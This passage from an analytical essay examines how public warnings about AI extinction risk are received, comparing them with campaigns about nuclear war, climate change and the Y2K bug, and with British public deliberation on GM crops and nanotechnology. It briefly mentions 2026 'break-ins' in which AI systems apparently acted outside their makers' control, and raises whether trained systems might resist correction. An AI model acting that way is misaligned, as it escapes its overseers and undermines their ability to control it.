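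### Is the warning an advertisement?

Critics often dismiss extinction warnings from AI companies as hype. They argue that executives who call a product powerful enough to end the world are trying to convince investors that it is valuable. They also argue that large companies want expensive rules, such as licences and compulsory tests, because smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them.

A company that only wanted publicity would warn in vague terms and resist any law that might delay its product, while a company that wanted to shut out rivals would lobby for strict rules. Critics who accuse a company of both motives can treat anything it does as proof, so it is fairer to ask which bills it supports and whom those bills would hurt.

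A warning can be true even if the speaker has either motive, but the motive affects how much listeners should learn from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive has a 60% chance of warning about extinction if he is afraid and a 40% chance if he isn't. A listener who initially thought he was as likely to be afraid as not should be only 60% sure that he is afraid after hearing the warning. Now suppose an employee would have to give up a fortune to speak, and has a 5% chance of giving the warning if she is afraid and a 0.5% chance if she isn't. A listener who started with the same even odds should end up about 91% sure that she is afraid.

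Some people who warn about AI have been willing to lose money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Jacob Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he would not profit if his warning raised the company's value.

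A sacrifice is evidence that people mean what they say, but they can still be wrong. Speaking out can also bring rewards. Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day of his thread, and Gizmodo expected him to have more career choices than the week before.

Accusations of hype are a practical problem for campaigns because many rely on quotes from executives whom the public distrusts. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Irreplaceable's appeal opens by saying that the people building AI say it could kill us all. Readers have reason to believe people who admit to endangering them, but readers who think the executives are advertising will take the statement as a sales pitch.

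When Engagious played a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. A campaign that relies on these three men could therefore widen the gap between the two groups, even if it never mentions a party.

Distrust of the signatories was not a leading reason for rejecting the extinction statement in 2023. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with it why, about 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Some respondents may not have known who had signed, and the AI companies were much less prominent then.

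Scientists may not easily replace executives as messengers. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a US panel surveyed from 2023 to 2025, found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI research causes unintended consequences. That belief is close to what the campaigns claim, so people who think AI scientists are careless may be quite willing to believe an AI scientist who says the same. Views of AI scientists were also less politicised than views of climate scientists, at least before 2026.

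### Was the September thread coordinated with the press?

Coxon's thread spread so fast that some people suspected a planned publicity campaign. He did plan the announcement, since he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. But sources often brief a newspaper in advance, and doing so doesn't show that anyone else wrote, paid for or directed the thread. Gizmodo, which was openly sarcastic about his sudden fame, mentions no evidence that anyone did.

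Evidence of wider coordination would mainly change how people interpret the replies. Hubinger and other Anthropic staff agreed quickly, which looked like colleagues deciding one by one that it was safe to speak. If they had arranged their replies beforehand, the speed would be less impressive, but they would still have put their names and jobs behind the claim. Coxon told Wired that his warning got through because of its timing.

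### Testing the messenger

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether the messenger matters in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. They randomly attributed the same short texts about AI's effects on the environment to either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing.

The messenger made almost no difference to people's responses, while the content had a large effect. On a scale from −100 to 100, a text about AI's energy use made people less hopeful about AI's environmental effects by 30 points when it came from a journalist and 28 when it came from a scientist. It also made them less hopeful about AI's effect on humanity in general, by about 10 points. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger significantly affected only people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge, and one such result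 among many could easily be due to chance.

But this comparison was unlikely to reveal much, because the journalists were reporting scientists' findings. Brodeur and colleagues didn't test anyone whom readers might suspect of a commercial motive or recognise as a political opponent. A better test for campaigners would randomly attribute one extinction warning to an AI executive, a researcher who had resigned, a university scientist, a Democratic senator or a Republican one. It would then measure the effects on liberals and conservatives separately. If a senator's name moved the two groups' views in opposite directions, that would be direct evidence that cues divide people over AI.

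### Campaigns that push the other way

Much of the industry's political money has not gone toward disputing the warnings. Two competing AI super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) spent $175 million on the 2026 primaries but ran no advertisements about AI. The figure comes from Safe to Say, a newsletter that advises supporters of AI regulation on what to say, so it is not a neutral source. The two committees wanted different policies, so only part of the money opposed stricter rules.

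Advertisements about other subjects can affect AI policy by influencing who is elected to Congress. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed an AI safety law, lost a congressional primary in 2026 after the AI industry campaigned against him. Such a defeat can discourage other politicians from taking up the issue without changing voters' opinions of AI. A counter-campaign could therefore succeed without any effect appearing in polls.

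The industry's supporters may have avoided the subject because their arguments about it are unpopular. Engagious also tested a script that promised great gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims, including that AI would solve its own energy problem or give children an endlessly patient tutor.

Proposals to stop American states from passing their own AI laws have met similar resistance. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports that voters in both parties overwhelmingly opposed them in three 2025 surveys. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI. Both organisations want stricter rules, but they are unusual allies because the Institute for Family Studies is best known for conservative work on marriage and family.

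### Different warnings for different voters

Campaigners who want to avoid a partisan split can choose messengers from both sides. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit, began a six-figure advertising campaign in June 2025 that showed different messages to different political audiences. The group's founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement and has run campaigns for Republican members of Congress. Conservatives who would not listen to a climate activist would probably listen to him.

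The case for tailored advertising rests on what is known about cues. If voters use a familiar name to decide whether a worry is meant for people like them, a well-known conservative can keep AI risk from looking like a liberal cause. But people who know the danger only through arguments chosen for their party may agree that something must be done but disagree about what, with one side wanting to beat China and the other wanting to stop building data centres. An advertisement aimed at one side can also reach the other, where the choice of messenger may backfire.

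Tailoring warnings to different audiences may also be less necessary than it seems. The August script that Engagious built around the Hugging Face break-in worked with men and women of both ideologies. Events are not inherently partisan, although politicians can make them so.

Single words can matter as much as names. Safe to Say cites a study of 60,000 people in which changing "ban" to "standards" shifted support by 9 to 20 points. Campaigners can honestly make that switch only if standards are what they want, because people who support standards have not agreed to a ban.

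### Despair and violence

Some critics worry less about average opinion than about the few people who take a warning hardest. Someone who is convinced that everyone will die by 2030 may see no point in finishing a degree or saving for old age. If the forecast is wrong, that person could be left without qualifications or savings. Researchers who question people straight after they read a warning would miss this harm, but they could use a follow-up survey to ask about sleep, hopelessness and plans for the future.

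Concern about violence grew after an episode at Stop AI, a group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, that wants to ban artificial general intelligence. Its members had used civil disobedience, and police had arrested some for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In late 2025, co-founder Sam Kirchner punched one of the group's leaders in a disagreement about the organisation, according to that leader. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared within days. The group feared he might attack OpenAI and contacted the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, but Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, and nobody has established what he intended.

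The case shows that people inside the movement considered violence by one of their own a real possibility. It doesn't show that warnings about extinction caused what happened, because the effect of fear of AI can't be separated, using the public record, from that of the quarrel within the group or anything else in his life. One case also isn't enough to estimate a rate of violence. For that, a researcher would need to count violent acts and threats by people who had heard the warnings and compare them with those by similar people who had not.

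Ordinary experiments are too small to measure violence this rare. Even if researchers had followed all 10,800 people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments for years and none had become violent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,600. This follows from a statistical rule of thumb that when an event never occurs among *n* people, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. Among 100 million people, that rate would mean almost 28,000 violent ones. The real number is surely far lower, but the experiments could not prove it. Even a rate of one in 10 million would mean ten violent people, enough to do serious harm.

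Campaigners and their critics therefore can't settle whether alarm is dangerous by citing mild average effects or the case of one missing man. Organisers can still reduce the risk by rejecting violence openly, giving frightened people something lawful and useful to do, and acting when a member seems to be changing, as Stop AI's members did when they saw the danger before anyone outside the group and reported it.

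## What did mass warnings about nuclear war, climate change and the year 2000 bug achieve?

Irreplaceable's call for a walkout over AI presents the 1982 nuclear freeze rally as a model. Researchers have studied warnings from that period, and later ones about climate change, more thoroughly than any warning about AI. The films they examined made people think and worry more about a danger, but the effects on behaviour were mostly small and short-lived. Warnings about the year 2000 bug led to a vast amount of work, though mainly by organisations repairing their own machines, and people still disagree about how much of it was necessary.

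### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and many of the survivors die of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched it, more than had watched any previous television film (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*). Officials under President Reagan had been saying that people could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and earth. ABC called the film apolitical, but its director told journalists that the network was spending millions to call Reagan a liar.

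Freeze campaigners, who wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, prepared for the broadcast for months. They obtained advance copies of the film, sent local groups kits for viewing parties and wrote a manual for members who had never given an interview. Physicians for Social Responsibility put its members on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Supporters of nuclear deterrence also expected the film to affect the public, and warned of hysteria. Volunteers staffed hotlines for distraught viewers, but few people called.

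The film *The Day After* did not persuade people to support a nuclear freeze. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. Views of armaments and nuclear war did not change much, and the one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed the many other studies, which questioned people minutes to months after the film. None found a measurable change in the nuclear policies people preferred.

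People thought about nuclear war more often, but only for several weeks. Fiske summarises results from Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who found that people became more pessimistic about what would follow an attack and that less-educated viewers in particular became more worried. These effects on awareness and concern were real, but many campaigners had hoped for a political awakening.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) argue in *Fallout From The Day After* that polls understated the film's effect by concentrating on government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and asked about feelings and intentions as well. After the broadcast, respondents rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and had less wish to survive one. They also had less faith that their own actions could help prevent it, although Fiske reports that most studies found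 no change in this. Even so, respondents were more likely to say they would act against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film. This fits poorly with Witte's model, in which people who lose faith in the remedy tend to avoid the subject.

People don't always act on their intentions. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. The White House switchboard took a day to count its calls, but Fiske found no flood of calls or letters to the government or the press. Many people who contacted antinuclear groups mainly wanted information.

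Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured also occurred in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around it, which was hard to avoid. Other news could also have contributed, since Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Crossen and colleagues avoided that problem by finishing on the evening of the broadcast, but this meant they could detect only immediate reactions.

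If publicity did reach people who never saw the film, pollsters should be careful about measuring an AI warning's effect by comparing people who saw the warning with people who didn't. Many people who never read Jacob Coxon's resignation thread heard about it on the news, so comparing them with his readers would make the thread's effect look too small.

Fiske offers two reasons why policy views didn't change. About 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if both sides took part, so support had limited room to grow, and the film did not argue for any policy. The film also came late, since Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982, as Powell points out in a master's thesis on nuclear fears.

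Public support for a nuclear freeze did not lead to one. Reagan opposed it and won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. AI campaigners are in a similar position, because most American voters already oppose building superintelligence but few rank AI among their top issues. A film that only increased agreement would not make AI a higher priority for voters. But Americans had been forming opinions about nuclear weapons since 1945. Their opinions about AI are much newer, so a warning about AI may have more influence on the policies they support.

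The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw it before the public did and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The magazine Mental Floss mentions long-standing speculation that the film helped bring about the 1987 treaty in which the superpowers agreed to eliminate a class of missiles.

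Overpeck found no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan continued to deploy new missiles in Europe and sped up research on a missile shield, which he thought the best way to prevent a nuclear war. He could still have changed course later, as Craig believes, but by 1987 the Soviet Union also had a new leader, and nobody can separate the film's influence from that of other events in those four years. If the film did change Reagan's mind, it did so at a private viewing, which would be much stronger evidence that a frightening film can sway a president than that a frightened public can change policy.

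### Could people picture a nuclear war?

Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After* worked because viewers could connect it to Hiroshima and other cities bombed in the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

This argument is weaker than it seems, at least for Americans. No enemy had destroyed a city on the American mainland, and more than half the population in 1983 was too young to remember the war. In a telephone survey that Fiske helped to run, people described what came to mind when they thought of nuclear war. Their answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete detail, and focused more on ruined buildings than on injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human suffering. One American respondent said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up," which is no more vivid than "AI could kill us all".

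Antinuclear activists had more detailed mental images of nuclear war. These images may have moved them to act, but Fiske thinks activists also formed the images by thinking about nuclear war so often.

Hiroshima proved that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, so a sceptic in 1983 could argue that deterrence would hold but could not dismiss the bomb as science fiction. AI campaigners had no comparable event until the break-ins of 2026. These were only partly comparable, but they made it harder to argue that an AI system would never act outside its makers' control.

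The break-ins are still a much weaker reference point than Hiroshima. Anyone who knew what one bomb had done to one city could work out roughly what thousands would do. The break-ins killed nobody, and experts disagree about most of the steps between a hacked website and human extinction. They are also hard to picture, because an attack doesn't change how a server looks.

The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island is probably a closer comparison. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, had opened about two weeks before the Pennsylvania reactor partly melted down. Overpeck notes that the film became caught up in the demonstrations that followed. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but it made a fictional danger look real. The break-ins may also have made the dangers described in warnings about AI look real.

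A researcher could test this with the method Fiske used. People would describe what they imagine when they hear "AI catastrophe", and raters who hadn't seen their other answers would count the concrete details. If the break-ins have become a reference point for imagining AI catastrophe, people who know about them should mention the actions of real AI systems more often and robots from films less often.

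### *An Inconvenient Truth*

*An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary starring former US vice president Al Gore, is mostly about the evidence for climate change and its likely consequences. It ends with a general call to action. Specific suggestions, such as driving less or planting a tree, appear only during the credits.

*"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) reports two studies, one of cinema-goers and one of students, which found that people who saw the film knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their emissions. But the student study suggested that willingness straight after the film did not necessarily lead to action a month later. *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*, in The Conversation, describes a British study in which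 people who watched selected clips from the film felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived.

*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) used sales records, instead of asking people, to test whether the film changed behaviour. The records came from Carbonfund, an American nonprofit that sells carbon offsets. Buyers of offsets help pay for projects that reduce emissions, to make up for their own. The records included the date and the buyer's zip code for 12,902 offsets sold between March 2006 and March 2008. Jacobsen compared areas within 10 miles of a zip code where a cinema showed the film with areas farther away.

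Areas near cinemas always bought more offsets, so he looked at how much sales changed. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (sales near cinemas during the film's run ÷ usual sales there) ÷ (sales elsewhere during the run ÷ usual sales there) − 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that monthly sales rise from 100 to 180 near cinemas and from 50 to 60 elsewhere. Sales are then 1.8 times their earlier level near cinemas and 1.2 times elsewhere. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, so the film raised sales by 50%. The division removes the effect of anything national that changed sales by the same proportion in both areas, such as a summer of alarming climate news.

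Jacobsen's real estimate was also about 50%, for June and July 2006. Sales in the two kinds of area had followed similar paths before the film and did so again afterwards, which makes another explanation unlikely. By October the effect was close to zero. Most of the offsets covered a year of emissions, so buyers who were still committed should have bought again the following summer, but sales didn't rise a second time. Carbonfund didn't remind buyers when their year ended. An AI group could easily test whether reminders help by writing again to a random half of the people who had signed a petition or contacted a politician.

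The effect was smaller than the percentage suggests. Jacobsen attributes 182 extra offset sales to the film, worth $16,150. He estimates that if other sellers had the same increase, the national total was roughly $646,000. That is about 3% of the roughly $20 million Americans spent on cinema tickets for the film in those two months.

Carbon offsets also gave worried viewers an unusually easy way to act, because each person could buy one alone, at a known price, and a company promised a specific result. People worried about superintelligence can't buy anything similar.

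Jacobsen and The Conversation both mention a larger change in Pew Research Center polls, where the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% around the film's release. Jacobsen thinks the film plausibly caused at least some of the rise. At about $6.50 a ticket, its $20 million in sales comes to some 3 million tickets, or one for every hundred Americans. Even if the film had changed every viewer's mind, the national figure would have risen by only about one point. The rest must have come from publicity about the film, other news or chance differences between the polls.

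### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In Roland Emmerich's 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down a major Atlantic current and brings on a new ice age. A giant wave floods Manhattan and tornadoes hit Los Angeles. Scientists thought such a current might shut down abruptly, but the film greatly exaggerated how fast the climate would respond.

*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) describes national surveys taken a week before the film's release and four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen it. In a later essay, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who hadn't seen the film. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could cause a new ice age. They were more supportive of climate policy, unlike viewers of *The Day After*, whose policy views had not changed.

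These comparisons controlled for politics and demographics, but people who were already interested in the climate may have been more likely to see the film. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by only about one point, because Leiserowitz estimates that 10% of the population saw it.

Leiserowitz also distinguishes concern from worry. Many Americans said they were concerned about global warming, but fewer actively worried about it, which he thinks helps explain why they ranked it low among political issues. The same distinction may apply to people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI.

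In a British study, Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge questioned some cinema-goers before they saw *The Day After Tomorrow* and others afterwards. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen the film wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases but were less likely to understand the science, the combination that critics of alarming campaigns fear most. Both groups had chosen to see the film, so this comparison is fairer than one between viewers and everyone else. However, the study can't show that anyone would have spent real money.

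There have been films like this about AI for decades. Trippenbach and colleagues say *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* gave people a way to imagine losing control of machines, but think such films also lead audiences to put an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. Someone frightened by *The Terminator* will probably watch for robots that hate people, which is not the danger that campaigners describe.

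Films like this also give campaigners a short time to correct mistakes. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that visits to six websites about global warming rose from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. Some organisations didn't put up their pages until the day of the release, so they missed the first week of extra interest. The freeze groups made better use of *The Day After* because they had their discussion guides ready before it aired.

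### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900. By the mid-1990s such code was in payroll systems, banks and power stations, and nobody knew how much of it would fail. The US Senate's special committee on the problem called it a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* in February 1999. In June 1998 the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, had said he didn't know whether it would be a bump in the road or cause a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

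Officials warning about the year 2000 bug were mainly trying to reach organisations. The US government held two "Y2K Action Weeks" for small businesses, and most Australian daily newspapers ran regular columns on the bug, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004). Officials also tried to keep households calm. The Senate committee later praised Alan Greenspan, the head of the Federal Reserve, for discouraging stockpiling, though some people still filled their cupboards with tinned food.

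Organisations did act, and programmers checked and rewrote millions of lines of code. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion, and Quiggin cites estimates of up to $500 billion worldwide. There was no serious disruption when the date came, though some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged people twice and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time.

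The year 2000 bug drew the largest response of these warnings, but that response is a poor guide to how people would react to a warning about AI. The calendar set the deadline, so nobody could dispute it. Programmers knew how to fix the bug, and a bank that fixed it protected its own business whatever its rivals did. AI campaigners have no agreed deadline or fix, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals.

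The wider public may not have needed to know about the year 2000 bug. The head of Italy's programme estimated in 1999 that only 15% of Italians knew what it was, and Italy still avoided a disaster.

### Judging a warning that people acted on

The Senate committee concluded that the spending was justified, while Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted. Neither was neutral, since the committee had issued some of the warnings and Quiggin had been one of the few sceptical newspaper commentators in Australia.

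Both sides of the dispute expected a quiet New Year's Day in countries that had made the repairs, so a quiet day there can't settle it. Countries that had done little are better evidence. The probabilities below are invented, and they assume someone who starts out thinking the bug was equally likely to be dangerous or mostly harmless.

| What happened | Chance of this if the bug was dangerous | Chance if it was mostly harmless | New belief that it was dangerous |
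|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster after thorough repairs | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| No disaster after few repairs | 30% | 99% | 23% |
| No disaster after few local repairs, but with software already repaired abroad | 70% | 99% | 41% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. The observer learns almost nothing from the result in the top row. The second row is Quiggin's best argument, since places that had done little to prepare also had few problems.

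His opponents argue that the third row is closer to the truth. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies issued repairs worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. An article in Newsday adds that many countries relied on computers less than the United States did. The committee thought that it had underestimated the work done abroad in the last two months of 1999 and that some failures had gone unreported. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett says that people overseas were embarrassed to admit their problems. These explanations are plausible, but the committee admitted that the quiet abroad had surprised it, so it offered its explanations only after its forecast had failed.

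The warnings about the year 2000 bug were clearly wrong about one important detail, the failure rate of chips built into equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but tests late in 1999 pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

Quiggin argues that officials could have known by early 1999 that most organisations should wait and repair whatever broke. In a later article, *Y2K*, he describes an exception for critical systems that depended on exact timing. Part of his evidence is a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. He knew of no failures of critical systems in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

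Zero was a reasonable best guess, but the true number could have been higher. By the rule of thumb for rare violence, the expected number for 1999 could have been as high as about 3. If that year accounted for 35% of failures, the remaining 65% could have included 5 or 6 failures of critical systems, and one in a power grid could have been very expensive. Organisations had also spent 1999 making repairs, which may be why nothing critical failed. The evidence supports repairing critical systems in advance and spending less on the rest. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, is similarly scornful of people who predicted disaster, but also of those who later called the repairs a waste of money.

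The public mostly remembered the year 2000 bug as a false alarm. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers in which 63% thought it had been mostly hype. According to The Conversation, opponents of climate policy and vaccination now use the bug as a reason to ignore other warnings.

A successful campaign for limits on superintelligence could lead to the same argument. If governments agreed to a worldwide ban and no catastrophe followed, campaigners would say the ban had worked and critics would say the danger had never existed. The dispute would be even harder to settle, because there would be no country without limits to use as a comparison.

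Organisations could have checked whether their year 2000 repairs were needed by keeping copies of some unrepaired programs, running them on isolated computers with the clocks set forward and counting the failures. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of this kind, and Australia's official account of its programme was a 17-page report with no comparison of costs and benefits. AI companies could avoid the same mistake by publishing records of the dangerous actions their safeguards stop, and tests of what the same systems do with the safeguards off.

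## Does organised public discussion inform people better than a campaign?

Public deliberation is organised discussion in which ordinary people hear balanced evidence, question experts and form a considered view. People who take part often learn a lot, and the evidence for that is better than any evidence that campaigns teach people about AI. But each event usually involves only a few dozen or a few hundred people, and those held on AI have mostly dealt with subjects that have little to do with human extinction.

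### Why Britain turned to dialogue

The older approach was to explain the facts and expect people to agree. It rests on what critics call the deficit model, which assumes that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, and that supplying the information will resolve the disagreement. Early surveys of scientific knowledge made this assumption look reasonable. In one described by the researcher Jane Gregory, people said they were very interested in science, but over a third believed that the Sun circles the Earth, and 46% did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things.

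The label may be unfair to the scientists it describes. Nerlich (2017), who had taken the model for granted for years, asked what original evidence showed that anyone held these views. But the assumption is easy to find in arguments about AI. MIRI, for instance, expects governments to deal with the danger once enough people understand it, while supporters of the industry often expect fear to fade as people learn what AI can do, and they can't both be right about what an informed public would think.

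In Britain, the cattle disease BSE did much to discredit the old approach of teaching the public the official position. Ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. People who had learned the official position well were worse informed about the risk than those who had ignored it.

Genetically modified (GM) food came next. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that GM tomato paste and cheese went on sale in the mid-1990s with little controversy. By 1999, according to Greenpeace UK's *A brief history of science and society*, shoppers were rejecting GM food in supermarkets.

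A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, held an inquiry and published *Science and Society* in 2000. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, wrote in an article for Parliament that it was set up because debates over BSE, biotechnology and radioactive waste had damaged public confidence in science. The committee described a "crisis of trust" and wrote, in a passage quoted by the development institute IIED, that the public expected "not merely to know what is going on, but to be consulted".

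The committee also argued that officials were treating some questions as scientific when they involved much more than science. It warned that leaving out people's moral and social concerns "invites hostility", according to edie's *House of Lords committee says scientists need to rebuild public's trust*. The same distinction applies to AI. Whether a trained system might resist correction is a technical question, but how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for new medicines is not. A person could know every relevant fact and still be unwilling to accept any risk.

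Institutions were slow to abandon the deficit model. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, the Open University (2016) said that "deficit" forms of communication had persisted, and recommended combining ordinary explanation with dialogue. Four years later, Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report* quoted experts who thought that people were still ignoring the Lords committee's recommendations.

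### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003, the British government held *GM Nation?*, a large-scale public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. The government promised to consider the public's views alongside those of its scientific advisers. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, call the debate an unprecedented experiment for the UK. Gaskell (2004) writes in *Science policy and society* that the debate's official aims included finding out what people thought "at the grass roots level".

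Anyone could attend the open meetings or fill in a feedback form. According to a column in The Independent, there were 675 public meetings and 36,557 forms. The organisers also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject and divided them into ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members looked into GM on their own in between.

Most volunteers who filled in forms were hostile to GM crops, and 54% never wanted to see them grown in Britain. The recruits were less decided at first and more willing to see possible benefits, but they grew more worried as they learned more, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. There were only 77 recruits and no comparison group, so this is weak evidence about what the whole country would have concluded.

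The 36,557 forms are weak evidence too. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but these forms came from people who cared enough to fill one in, and collecting ten times as many would not have removed that bias. Members of the evaluation team surveyed the general public soon after the debate and found that about 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and most of the rest were in between. Questions about crops and food are not identical, but public opposition was probably weaker than the forms suggested. A petition against superintelligence is weak evidence of public opinion for the same reason, however many people sign it.

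In a later book, Horlick-Jones and colleagues judge the debate flawed but say it succeeded in getting many people interested and producing considered discussion of complex matters. According to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), a news item on an anti-GM campaign site, Members of Parliament called the debate "an opportunity missed" and said the government had not spent enough on it. Participants also lacked some of the most relevant evidence, because the results of the government's own field trials came out in October, three months after the debate had ended.

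In March 2004 ministers decided there was no scientific case for a general ban and approved one type of GM maize, with conditions. Bayer, the company behind it, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. A hostile public may have made the ministers and the company more cautious, but the field trials had also counted against other GM crops, so the debate's own influence is impossible to isolate.

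### Nanotechnology and a result that points the other way

Scientists working on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, hoped to avoid a repeat of the quarrel over GM. In 2005, residents of Halifax, in northern England, questioned experts over several weeks as members of NanoJury UK. The jurors did not reject the technology, but they wanted companies to test and label products containing manufactured nanoparticles. American researchers held similar panels at six sites in 2008.

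Others expected public support for nanotechnology to grow on its own as awareness spread. Polls showed that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, and that those who said they did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

One study measured the values of about 1,850 Americans, including how far they favoured individual freedom over collective welfare and whether they minded social inequality. Some participants read a short, balanced text on nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks before giving their opinions, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, people with different values held fairly similar views. Reading the text made people with individualistic values who were comfortable with inequality more favourable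 to nanotechnology, and people with egalitarian, communal values more wary of it.

According to a summary by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, values guide which information people look for as well as how they interpret it. This would explain the polls, because if people who already like new technology are the ones who read about nanotechnology, familiarity and approval will go together even if reading changes nobody's mind.

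In a research brief for the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), Kahan reports that about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing of nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion from the start on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. A campaign leaflet about AI might therefore divide the public even if it is fair.

### How discussion can teach people whom a text divides

The best evidence that deliberation informs people comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give people briefing materials that experts have checked for balance, and bring them together in small moderated groups. The groups question experts who disagree with one another, and participants then retake the survey. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on the influence of chatbots, summarises research in which participants gained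 measurable knowledge and often changed their views substantially. On complex policy questions, opposing sides also tended to move closer together.

These findings don't contradict Kahan's, partly because people can learn more about a subject without coming to agree on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that individualists and egalitarians each get 4 out of 10 on a quiz about nanotechnology, and that half of each group supports it. After reading a balanced text, both groups get 7 out of 10, but support rises to 70% among individualists and falls to 30% among egalitarians, which opens a gap of 40 percentage points.

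The participants' experiences were also very different. Kahan's participants read alone for a few minutes, and could remember the sentences that suited them and skip the rest. In a small group, someone who mentions only the benefits will probably meet someone who wants to discuss the risks, and participants can ask the experts about a false claim. Fishkin similarly says in a Colorado Politics article (2026) that "people do not just acquire information, they gain access to arguments" for and against a proposal.

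Discussion doesn't always bring people together, though. *DeliberationBench* limits its claim to complex policy matters and excludes issues that are mainly symbols of identity. American opinion on AI has begun to divide by party, but the gap is still modest on most questions, so deliberation would be more likely to bring people together now than after the parties had taken firm positions. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing policy with strangers may also be more open-minded than those who refuse.

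Balance alone may not be enough for a campaign to inform people well. A video that gives both sides of the argument about extinction is fairer than one that gives only the frightening side, but viewers still watch it alone, without organised discussion.

### What people have discussed when they discussed AI

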